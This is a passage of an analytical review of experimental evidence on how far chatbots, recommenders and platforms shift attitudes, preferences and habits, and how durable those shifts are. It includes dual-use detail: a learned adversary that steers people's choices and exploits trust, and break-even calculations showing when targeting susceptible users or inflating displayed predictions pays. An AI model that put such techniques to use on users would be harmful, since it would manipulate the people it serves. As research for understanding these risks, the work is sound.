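In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate is that letters, phone calls and canvassing have zero effect on whom Americans vote for in a general election. Chance decided which voters a campaign contacted in these experiments, and its opponents didn't know which ones, so the result can't be explained by opposing campaigns cancelling each other out.

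Kalla and Broockman argue that by election day voters have already heard the arguments, and that most of them want no information beyond the candidates' party labels. Campaign contact did persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't use party labels to choose between the options. Basic income resembles a ballot measure in this respect, so opinions about it should be easier to change than votes for president.

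Chatbots have also moved opinions of candidates, though by less than they moved opinions of policies. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues in which about six minutes of conversation shifted support for American presidential candidates by nearly 4 points out of 100. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Both results come from people who had agreed to take part in a survey, whereas the voters in most of Kalla and Broockman's experiments could throw the leaflet away or shut the door, and received other messages for weeks before they voted.

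### How quickly people move back

Most of the persuasive effect disappears within months. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. For the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation study received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

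Changes in feelings about political opponents can fade even faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats spent five minutes talking with a chatbot about either cats and dogs or how Republicans think about environmental policy. The political conversation made them warmer towards Republicans, but most of the effect was gone a week later. The remaining effect was strongest among the more extreme half of participants.

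*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that conversations with a persuasive chatbot shifted moral judgments, and that the shift was at least as large two weeks later. But only about 45 people completed the follow-up, and the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043). Larger studies would have to replicate the finding before it could outweigh the evidence that attitudes return to where they started.

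Repeated persuasion might make a change last, but few experiments have tested this. Velez and colleagues asked participants about basic income every week and found no sign that the covert effect grew. Their chatbot argued its assigned side an average of only 1.2 times per person in eight weeks. If two-thirds of an effect disappears within a month, the effects of such rare exposures are unlikely to add up. A chatbot that someone argued with every day could have a different effect.

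### From an attitude to a break-even threshold

The social media pilot shows how to compare a measured effect with the break-even threshold from the second section. Velez and colleagues surveyed the pilot's participants repeatedly after removing the slanted instructions.

| Time since the first survey | Remaining shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17 |
| 3 weeks | 0.10 |
| 5 to 8 weeks | 0.06 to 0.08 |
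| About 9 weeks | 0.03 |

Suppose the pilot was a single exposure and its effect was gone after the last survey. Joining the measurements with straight lines and adding up the area underneath gives a total effect of 0.83 standard deviation-weeks. The full shift of 0.17 standard deviations would give the same total if it lasted 4.8 weeks, the exposure's effective lifetime, and then vanished.

Suppose that the news reader from the second section, who clicks on favoured posts with probability 0.4, visits once a day. Showing this reader one disliked post loses the recommender 0.3 clicks on average. If the post's effect on clicking lasts as long as the shift in the pilot, the recommender has about 34 visits to recover those clicks. To do so, the post must raise the click probability by about 0.009, which is 2.2 per cent of 0.4.

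Comparing this with a shift in attitude also requires assuming that a reader clicks whenever their interest at that moment exceeds some level, that interest follows a bell curve, and that an exposure moves interest by as many standard deviations as it moved attitudes in the pilot. The break-even shift is then 0.023 standard deviations, and the measured shift is more than seven times as large.

The margin disappears if the post drives away even a few readers. The next table assumes that readers would otherwise visit every day for a year.

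| Readers who leave because of the post | Break-even shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.14 |
| 2 in 100 | 0.25 |

Influence of the measured strength would gain the recommender clicks overall if one reader in 100 left, but not if two did. Fading makes departures matter more, because the recommender gains for only about five weeks from readers who stay but loses a year of clicks from those who leave. Velez and colleagues measured how willing people were to keep using the chatbot, not how many would have left, so their experiment does not show which row applies.

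The assumed lifetime of the effect is probably not a large overestimate. In the 2026 follow-up, 1.9 of the original 12.9 points remained after a typical gap of ten months. If the effect only ever shrank, its total over those ten months was at least equal to six weeks at full strength. The size of the shift is less certain, because the pilot's confidence interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.25 standard deviations. The weakest assumption is that attitudes carry over into clicks, because AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated in the petition and donation experiments. In this example, about an eighth of the shift would have to carry over for influence to be worthwhile when nobody leaves.

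### Who moves most

In the 2025 study, the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people by an estimated 15.9 points overall, but by 26.5 points among those who had disagreed at the start. Part of the difference arises because people who already agree have less room to move, so someone at 90 out of 100 can go up by only 10. Still, in the 2026 experiments, 48 per cent of initial opponents ended up supporting the AI's position, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders.

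A system may be able to infer someone's starting opinion from what they have read or written, but finding out how easily they change their mind is harder. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used a questionnaire designed to measure susceptibility to persuasion. Across three experiments combined, people who scored one standard deviation higher were 3.9 points more likely to be persuaded, and people who enjoy thinking hard were more resistant. If the relationship between score and persuasion is linear, the most susceptible tenth would be about 7 points more likely to be persuaded than the average person. Within single experiments, the questionnaire predicted little. Velez and colleagues found a larger covert effect among people who trusted the platform (0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

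Tailoring the message to each person, as distinct from choosing whom to persuade, has added little so far. Giving models information about the person they were talking to, or training them on such information, increased persuasion by only 0.43 points in the 2025 study. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) note in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* that tailoring works only if different groups respond differently to the same message, and researchers disagree about whether they do.

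Targeting can be profitable even when influencing everyone would lose money. Suppose a strategy gains 5 clicks from each of 50 susceptible users and loses 0.3 clicks from each of 950 others. Using it on all 1,000 loses 35 clicks. If a crude test picks out 60 per cent of the susceptible users and, by mistake, 20 per cent of the others, using the strategy only on those 220 people gains 93 clicks, although fewer than one in seven of them is susceptible. In this example, the strategy gains clicks overall when susceptible users make up more than 5.7 per cent of its targets, barely above their 5 per cent share of all users.

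*What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017), a summary for practitioners, describes how the canvassing organization Working America ran experiments early in an election to find out which groups of voters responded. In one state, targeting those groups produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition. The groups also stayed persuadable until election day. They were hard to predict without experiments, and in some elections the experiments found no persuadable groups. Such experiments also require money and expertise that few campaigns have, whereas a large online platform can run them routinely.

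## How far tastes, choices and habits can be moved

Feeds and online shops depend more on what people like, what they choose and how often they return than on what they believe. Experimenters can strongly shift a choice at the moment someone makes it. Lasting changes in preference are much smaller and harder to demonstrate, and changes in habit fall between the two.

### Ratings that follow a prediction

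Many recommenders show people a predicted rating for an item and later ask for their own. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) found that people's own ratings move towards the predicted one. An earlier conference paper by the same team, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, describes the three laboratory experiments in detail.

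In the first experiment, 206 people watched an episode of a little-known situation comedy and rated it from 1 to 5. Before watching, some were told that a recommender expected them to give it 4.5, and others that it expected 1.5, though the researchers had made up both numbers. The first group gave the episode 3.48 on average and the second 2.78, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. People who saw no prediction gave it 3.22. The second experiment used a working recommender and secretly raised or lowered some of its predictions by 1.5 points. The two groups' ratings differed by 0.52 points. In the third, 61 people rated jokes, and each point added to or taken off the displayed prediction moved their ratings by an average of 0.35 points.

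These experiments changed what people reported, but probably not how much they enjoyed the show. In the first experiment, the number moved ratings about as much when people saw it only after the episode, too late to affect their viewing, as when they saw it before. When the researchers made the number less credible by describing the recommender as an early version still under test, the difference shrank to 0.25 points and was no longer statistically significant. People apparently treated the prediction as evidence about what they thought. None of the three experiments tested whether anyone went on to watch a second episode, although *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that recommendations affect economic behaviour as well as ratings.

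Whether a recommender gains from this effect depends on how its designers score it. Suppose it predicts a 4 for an episode that the viewer would otherwise have rated 3. If the viewer's rating moves 35 per cent of the way toward the prediction, it becomes 3.35, and the measured error falls from 1 to 0.65. The system looks more accurate than it is, but it still scores best by displaying its actual estimate, because a wrong prediction moves the rating only part of the way toward it. A recommender rewarded for high ratings could gain about a third of a point per rating by raising every displayed prediction by a point. This would require no planning ahead and would work until people stopped believing the predictions.

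### Liking what is familiar

In the simulations by Curmei and colleagues, tastes changed mainly through mere exposure, the tendency to like what one sees often. Robert Bornstein combined 208 experiments in *Exposure and Affect* (1989) and found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, or a difference of roughly half a standard deviation between people with more and less exposure.

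Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, found that liking typically rises with repetition at first and then falls. In the formula that Curmei and colleagues used for exposure, repetition always moves a preference closer to the item, so a simulation based on it alone may exaggerate how much a feed can change preferences through repetition. Many of the mere-exposure experiments used unfamiliar shapes, words or faces, which people had no earlier reason to like or dislike. A viewer who has disliked horror films for years may respond differently.

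### Defending a choice one never made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the face they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People objected at the time to only 13 per cent of the swaps, and counting every later sign of suspicion raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. Most people explained a choice they had not made, and some praised features that only the wrong face had. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

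The false choice also affected later choices. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) had 40 people choose between the same faces a second time in the same session. They picked the same face again in 93 per cent of ordinary pairs but in only 57 per cent of swapped pairs, and in 44 per cent of those where they had not noticed the swap. At the end, they rated each face out of 10. Rejected faces averaged 5.2 if the experimenter had presented them as the person's choice, and 4.6 otherwise.

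This design avoids a problem with older research on how choosing affects preferences. Psychologists used to have people rate several items, choose between two of them, and rate them all again. The chosen item's rating usually rose. Chen and Risen pointed out in 2010 that this would happen even if preferences never changed, because ratings are noisy and a choice reveals which item the person really prefers, so the second rating tends to move toward the choice. With the card trick, the experimenter determines which face people believe they chose. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined studies that avoid the problem and concluded that choosing does change preferences.

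### What remains after a week

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such changes last. In the first experiment, 140 people at a Swedish university used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 political proposals from 0 to 100. The tablet then displayed four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the opposite side of the scale. People could correct any answer and did so for 48 per cent of the altered ones. They rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later. The table shows the share of answers at each later rating that were on the opposite side of the scale from the original answer.

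| Original answer | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 11% | 12% |
| Altered, and corrected by the participant | 10% | 10% |
| Altered, and accepted by the participant | 73% | 41% |

The last row overstates the effect of the alteration, because people tended to accept changes to answers they were less sure of. The tablet altered answers at random, so a fairer comparison includes all the altered answers, whether or not people corrected them. About 26 per cent of those were on the opposite side a week later, compared with 12 per cent of unaltered ones. Altering an answer moved attitudes by 12.8 points on the scale within minutes and 4.6 points after a week, so nearly two-thirds of the effect had gone. Strandberg and colleagues report that an earlier study by Taya and colleagues found a short-term change in preferences for faces but no effect a week later.

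Half the participants also had to give reasons for their answers. When participants accepted an alteration, giving reasons made the immediate shift 9.6 points larger. A second experiment, with 232 people, showed the same pattern. People may partly be persuading themselves, and a chatbot could encourage this by telling someone they have a preference and asking them to explain it.

A lasting change in someone's answer could reflect a change in memory rather than preference. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people answered a questionnaire, were shown their answers with some altered, and were later asked to recall their original answers. Where they had not noticed an alteration, 68 per cent of the recalled answers had moved towards the false one. Someone who misremembers their answer may repeat the false version to be consistent. This might not matter for a platform that acts on stated preferences,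 but a false memory of an answer does not necessarily change what a person enjoys.

### Did people really not notice?

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) challenges the idea that people fail to notice the swaps. In two experiments with 64 people in total, a computer showed participants the picture they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen, while a camera measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Their pupils widened more on swapped trials whether or not they reported the swap, and afterwards participants identified swaps they had not reported. The paper concludes that many people notice but are reluctant to say so. Only 11 participants in the first experiment had usable data for swaps they never reported, so some comparisons rest on few people, and a computer display differs from a card trick. Still, silence is weak evidence that someone has accepted a choice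 as their own.

*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), an Argentine study, found that people were less confident in altered answers even when they did not detect the alteration, but it found no change in voting intentions. That contradicts *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013), an experiment during a Swedish election campaign in which people detected at most 22 per cent of the alterations and some changed how they intended to vote. *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback made people see themselves, "at least momentarily", as more open to rival candidates.

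### An optimizer trained to steer choices

In all these experiments, a person designed the trick. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan had a learning algorithm find its own tricks, which makes their study the closest test so far of an optimizer steering people's decisions. They call the algorithm an *adversary*, although its goal can also be benign.

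The researchers first record how people behave in a simple task and train a neural network to predict each person's next choice from their earlier ones. They then use reinforcement learning to train the adversary against this network, rewarding it whenever the simulated person does what the researchers want. This training takes hundreds of thousands of steps, far more practice than real people could provide. Finally, the trained adversary faces new people, while the network gives it a running summary of each person's choices.

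In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen, and each choice produced a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. The adversary had to make people prefer one of the squares, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, so it could control only when the rewards were available. The 157 participants chose the target square 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent one might expect when both squares have the same number of rewards.

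Simulations show that the adversary gave the target square several rewards early on, until the simulated person settled on it. It then assigned the other square's rewards to moments when the person was unlikely to choose that square, so most of them went unseen. If the person switched, it briefly assigned rewards to the target square more often. A feed can use timing in a similar way, because it has a limited stock of good videos and controls when each one appears.

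In the second task, people were asked to press a key for common symbols and not for rare ones. The adversary chose the order of the 350 symbols but not the number of each kind, and it had no information about the person's responses. It placed more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people make more mistakes. The 139 participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

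The third was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could send any part of them to the adversary. The amount sent tripled, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximize its own earnings returned generous amounts at first, to build trust, then sharply less, and nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a partner that returned random amounts. Another adversary, trained to equalize earnings, produced a smaller earnings gap between the two players than either of these.

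The selfish adversary resembles the systems in the second section, which give up reward early to earn more later. It changed what people expected from their partner, not what they wanted, but that may be enough for a system that needs only a few more rounds.

Steering people depended heavily on having a good model of them. The adversary for the first task achieved 76 per cent against the network that simulated people, and about three-quarters of its advantage over chance carried over to real people. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm, Q-learning, achieved only 58 per cent when Dezfouli and colleagues tested it on the same network. They also warn that a network trained on ordinary behaviour may predict badly in the unusual situations an adversary creates.

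The stakes were tiny and nobody had a reason to care which square they picked, so the adversary could steer people without overcoming any existing taste. The researchers measured behaviour only while the adversary was active, so the results don't show whether its influence lasts.

Later work has extended these ideas but has not tested them on choices that matter more to people. *Position* (2025) argues that attacks on AI-assisted decisions should take human psychology into account, and proposes one that exploits timing in a series of decisions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* uses similar methods to help people. It uses records of 142 participants to train a policy that chooses which kind of AI assistance to offer, aiming to make people's decisions more accurate and teach them about the task. Because the training uses existing records,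 researchers can inspect a policy before anyone encounters it.

### Nudges and advertisements

An adversary that adapts to each choice has far more control than most attempts to influence behaviour, so nudges are a better guide to the effect of a single message or screen. Nudges change how a choice is presented without forbidding any option or changing prices much. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 200 studies with over two million participants and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Nudges that changed the structure of a choice, for example by setting a default, worked better than those that gave information or reminders.

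Much of that average may come from journals favouring studies that found an effect. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and got a corrected estimate of 0.04 standard deviations, with an interval from 0 to 0.14. The effects still varied a lot between studies, so some nudges may work well even though the average is close to zero.

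*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers every trial run by two large American nudge units, which test nudges for public agencies. Because these trials include failures that a journal might never have printed, their average needs no statistical correction for selective publication. The nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for trials in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70 per cent of the difference. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges.

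An effect of 1.4 points is small, but a large platform can easily detect it. For an action that 40 per cent of people already take, this requires about 20,000 people in each group, by the rule from the fourth section. A platform can also try hundreds of designs and keep the best, which may have a larger effect than 1.4 points, the average over everything the nudge units tried. But a nudge usually affects only the decision in front of the person, so it can produce a click now without making the next one more likely.

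Television advertising has to influence people for longer, because viewers buy the product days or weeks later. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) studied 288 brands of consumer goods. For the median brand, doubling advertising would raise sales by about 1 per cent. For more than 80 per cent of brands, the last dollar spent on advertising lost money. On this evidence, most of the companies advertised more than was profitable. They may have continued because the returns are hard to measure, as Lewis and Rao found.

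### Habits and self-control

A feed could get people to use it more by making them used to opening it, without changing what they like. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, ran an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users to separate two reasons why people might use social media more than they would like. If use is *habit-forming*, using an app today makes a person want to use it more tomorrow. A person with a *self-control problem* uses it more today than they had planned, whether or not today's use affects tomorrow's.

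To measure habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of social media, web browsers and YouTube over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. After the payments stopped, it remained 19 minutes a day below the control group's over the next three weeks and 12 minutes below over the three weeks after that. Without habit, it should have returned to normal as soon as the payments ended.

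To measure self-control problems, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave some participants an app for setting daily limits on their own future use, without paying them to set any. Access to the app reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. This suggests self-control problems, because people who always keep to their plans would have no reason to restrict themselves. Using a model fitted to all these results, the researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. Those minutes count fully towards the objective of a feed that maximizes time spent, although users had planned to spend them on something else.

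The experiment also suggests that people do not take habit formation into account. Participants knew about the payments in advance but did little to prepare. Someone who understood that using the apps less now makes it easier to use them less later would have started cutting back early.

The measured habit effect is large enough to matter for an optimizer. For every 56 minutes that participants cut from their use while being paid, they cut another 31 over the six weeks after the payments ended. If habits build up as easily as they wear off, a feed that increased someone's use by an hour a day for three weeks would gain roughly half that total again over the next six weeks without doing anything more. That habits build up this easily is a strong assumption, because the experiment only reduced use. Some of the persistence may also have causes other than habit, since participants might have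 discovered that they did not miss the apps or removed them from their phones.

About a third of the reduction in use remained over the first three weeks after the payments ended. A similar share of the effect of the altered political answers remained, but after only one week. The comparison is rough because three weeks of changed behaviour is a far stronger treatment than one false answer on a tablet. A feed can provide the stronger kind of treatment every day.

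### How constant preferences are over years

Panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly over several years, show how much preferences change in ordinary life. Economists have mostly tracked willingness to take risks, patience about money, and social preferences such as generosity and trust. In a two-year field study, Meier and Sprenger (2015, *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*) had about 1,400 people choose between smaller payments soon and larger ones later. The overall pattern of choices did not change, and individuals' choices were fairly similar from year to year, although some people's changed for no reason the researchers could identify. *Are Risk Preferences Stable?* (Schildberg-Hörisch, 2018) describes attitudes to risk as moderately stable, with gradual changes over a lifetime and other changes after events such as economic crises.

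*Stability of experimental and survey measures of risk, time, and social preferences* (Chuang and Schechter, 2015) reviews earlier studies and follows households in Paraguay for several years. People's choices in experimental games poorly predicted their choices years later, while their survey answers were more stable.

A weak correlation between people's choices in two different years can come from measurement noise rather than a change in preferences. Suppose choices in a game correlate at 0.4 over five years. If they correlate at only 0.5 when people repeat the game a week later, most of the inconsistency is noise, and the five-year correlation between the underlying preferences is about 0.8. Many panel studies lack a short-term retest, so they cannot show whether preferences changed or the test was unreliable.

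A stable preference may still give way to deliberate influence. Most people's surroundings push them in several directions at once, whereas an optimizer can push the same way every day. Strandberg and colleagues cite a study in which party affiliation held steady for almost four decades, yet their own participants defended political positions opposite to the ones they had marked a few minutes earlier.

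A recommender would gain more from shifting someone's interest in a particular kind of video than from changing a general trait such as patience. There is much less evidence on how stable such interests are over years than there is for general traits. Experiments on specific tastes have rarely lasted longer than a week or two, and most used items that people had little reason to care about.

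## Feeds, advertising and notifications in the field

Online platforms can randomly assign millions of people to different versions of a service and follow them for a year or more. These experiments show whether annoying or distracting people still benefits the platform after they have had time to react.

### Learning to ignore advertisements

People who keep seeing poor advertisements learn to ignore them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how they measured this on Google's search pages. An ordinary A/B test can't easily measure it. A group shown more advertisements for three months will click on more of them simply because there are more. Any gradual loss of interest in each advertisement has a much smaller effect on clicks, which seasonal swings or system updates can hide.

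The Google team therefore ends the test by showing both groups the same advertisements for a while. Any remaining difference in how readily they click must come from what they saw earlier. To get results sooner, the team also picks new users every day from among those who normally see the usual advertisements, and gives them the extra ones for that day only. These users see the same kind of page as the group that has had extra advertisements for months, so a difference in clicking reveals what the long exposure has taught people. (Google tracked cookies in browsers, so a "user" here is not quite a person.)

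Across ten changes to Google's advertising system, people's willingness to click on advertisements gradually rose or fell, then levelled off. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) attribute the direction to the quality of the advertisements people had seen, including the pages they linked to. Google changed its advertising auction in 2011 to account for these effects. It also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and O'Brien say benefited both the business and users.

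The new auction creates an incentive to change people, because it rewards an advertisement for making them more willing to click on later ones. This worked in users' favour because they became more willing to click when they were shown better advertisements. But this kind of objective would equally reward any other way of making people click more.

### What a long view costs and saves

Pandora, an American music-streaming service, ran a larger test of the same trade-off. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine levels of advertising for 21 months from June 2014. The group with the most advertising heard 84 per cent more advertisements per hour than the group with the least.

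In an experiment at Pandora, a 10 per cent increase in advertising reduced listening by about 0.2 per cent at first and by 0.7 per cent at the end. The effect kept growing for a year or more, so a one-month test would have missed about two-thirds of it. Most of the loss came from people listening on fewer days or quitting Pandora, and less than a fifth came from shorter listening on the days they used it. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, which describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, also found that listening took over a year to settle. At Yahoo, people who saw intrusive advertisements on the front page generated up to 6 per cent less traffic, and *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* reports that the reduction continued over sixty days.

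Pandora's long-run loss of listening was three times the short-run loss but still small. Adding one advertisement per hour, a 28 per cent increase, cut listening by 2.1 per cent, so listeners would have heard roughly 25 per cent more advertisements in total. If every advertisement had earned the same, advertising revenue would have risen even over the long run. The full calculation depends on what advertisers pay and what the music costs, and the researchers' agreement with Pandora did not allow them to publish it. The available figures show that annoying listeners cost Pandora more over a longer period, but not that it was unprofitable.

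Each additional advertisement per hour raised the share of listeners who ended up with an ad-free subscription by 0.14 percentage points and the share who had stopped listening by the final month by 0.34 points. Listeners aged 55 or over were twice as likely as those under 25 to respond by subscribing, and the younger ones were more likely to leave. A system planning for revenue could use this pattern to play more advertisements to the people most likely to pay to avoid them. According to Goli and colleagues, the later Pandora study found that shifting advertisements between users could raise subscription profits without lowering advertising profits, possibly leaving listeners worse off.

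In the earlier example of the news reader, a persuasive post that readers disliked stopped being worth showing once somewhere between one and two readers in 100 left because of it. Pandora lost fewer, about one listener in 300, by adding an advertisement to every hour for up to 21 months. If a single unwelcome post drives away no more people than that, the risk of losing them gives a recommender little reason not to show it. An offensive political post may drive away more people than another advertisement would, though, and Pandora's experiment didn't measure that difference.

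### When a short test gets the sign wrong

In some platform experiments, the long-run result reversed the short-run one. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects examples from company statements, leaked documents and a workshop with staff from seven platforms.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
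| Facebook switched off some quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group | Posts seen up about 0.4% after a month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| YouTube began to maximize watch time as well as clicks | Fewer clicks | More users kept returning |

All three fit the clickbait example in the second section, where disappointed readers click less later. YouTube reported its own results, and it has an incentive to publicize cases where restraint helped the company. The Facebook result is harder to dismiss on those grounds because it comes from internal documents and a journalist's book.

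Taking a long view doesn't give a company reason to drop engagement as a target altogether. When Facebook gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2018, their time on the site was down by 3 per cent after ten days and still falling. In a 2020 experiment, chronological feeds reduced time spent over three months by an average of 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. Twitter has kept some users on a chronological feed since 2016, and by the time of a 2022 paper they were seeing about 38 per cent fewer posts per day than other users. People may use ranked feeds more because the feeds serve them better or because they are harder to put down, and time spent doesn't show which.

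### How far ahead a feed looks

The ranking formula in a typical feed is close to myopic. For each post, it takes the predicted probabilities of a click, a like and a share, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Yan reports in *Push Notifications* that Twitter found most recommendation engines similarly myopic, favouring immediate responses over long-term satisfaction.

The people who choose between formulas introduce longer horizons. According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. They may also judge a team over 6 to 12 months by comparing users who received its changes with a group that did not. Such choices resemble the selection among myopic copies that Krueger and colleagues simulated. A formula that happens to change users in a profitable way can survive a two-week test if the profit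 arrives in that time. If the profit takes a year, the formula has an advantage only where someone is still measuring by then.

Companies want to know which weights keep the most users over the long run, but they have no agreed method for finding them. Experiments must be large and long, so a company can test only a small share of the possible combinations. Past records are plentiful but biased in the same way as advertisers' records. The same noise therefore makes it hard to learn both slow forms of influence and how to serve people over the long run. Reinforcement learning, which several large platforms have looked at, could make the ranking itself take longer-term results into account.

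### Fewer notifications

A notification produces a visit now but may irritate the recipient. People who get too many may turn notifications off or delete the app, and Yan points out that the company then permanently loses a way to reach them.

Instagram's older model chose notifications by how likely people were to click on them, which tends to favour people who would have opened the app anyway. A newer model estimates how much difference each notification makes and sends those with the largest effect. Meta (2022), Instagram's parent company, reports that this substantially reduced the number of notifications without causing a decline in engagement, though its summary of the results gives no figure for either.

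In one sense, the new model influences people more precisely than the old one, because it targets those whose behaviour a notification will change. It also interrupts people less. Whether they benefit depends on why the notification changes their behaviour. It could tell someone about a friend's message they would have been sorry to miss, or it could draw back someone who was trying to stay away.

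### What people click on and what they say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranking with users' stated wishes. In February 2023, 806 users were shown, in random order, the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. For each tweet, they reported whether they wanted to see more like it.

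Readers liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall than the chronological feed's, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those tweets expressed far more anger than the political tweets in the chronological feed (0.75 standard deviations) and made readers angrier (0.37). Across all tweets, the algorithm's selection contained more hostility towards the other political side and left readers feeling worse about that side.

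Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm. It could therefore raise engagement with political tweets that people say they would rather not see. The algorithm may only have learned what already holds people's attention, without changing anyone, which Hardt and colleagues would count as learning rather than steering. The result still shows feedback bias in a deployed system, and the comparison may understate it, because the accounts people choose to follow reflect what the algorithm showed them earlier.

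Ranking by stated wishes would have its own problems. When Milli and colleagues selected the ten tweets each person rated highest, the selection was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it left out the other side's tweets, including attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with more tweets might find political ones that were both civil and welcome.

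Platforms also have far less data on what people want than on what they click. Cunningham and colleagues report that users rarely answer surveys or change settings, so companies train models to predict how people would answer. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2, which means the predictions explain only about 4 per cent of the variation. Facebook users give about 200 positive reactions for every negative one. Leaving a setting alone does not show that someone is content with it, either. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72 per cent did so, but when the number was hidden by default, 35 per cent left it hidden.

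### Do feeds change political attitudes?

During the 2020 US election, Meta worked with academics to change the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* describes three of these experiments. One removed reshared posts, one put posts in chronological order, and one cut posts from like-minded sources by a third. All three changed what people saw, but none had a detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes.

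Later experiments did not need the platforms' cooperation. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter. The extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic views down for some people and added more of them for others. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people, testing five rankings, most designed to reduce hostility between the parties. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) instead paid 4,965 users to use either X's algorithm or its chronological feed.

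| Change to the feed | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, three changes | Up to 3 months | None detected |
| X, fewer hostile posts | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| X, more hostile posts | 7 days | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
| Facebook, Reddit and X, five new rankings | Up to 6 months | Polarization 0.03 standard deviations lower |
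| X, algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | Policy views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, polarization unchanged |
| X, algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | None detected |

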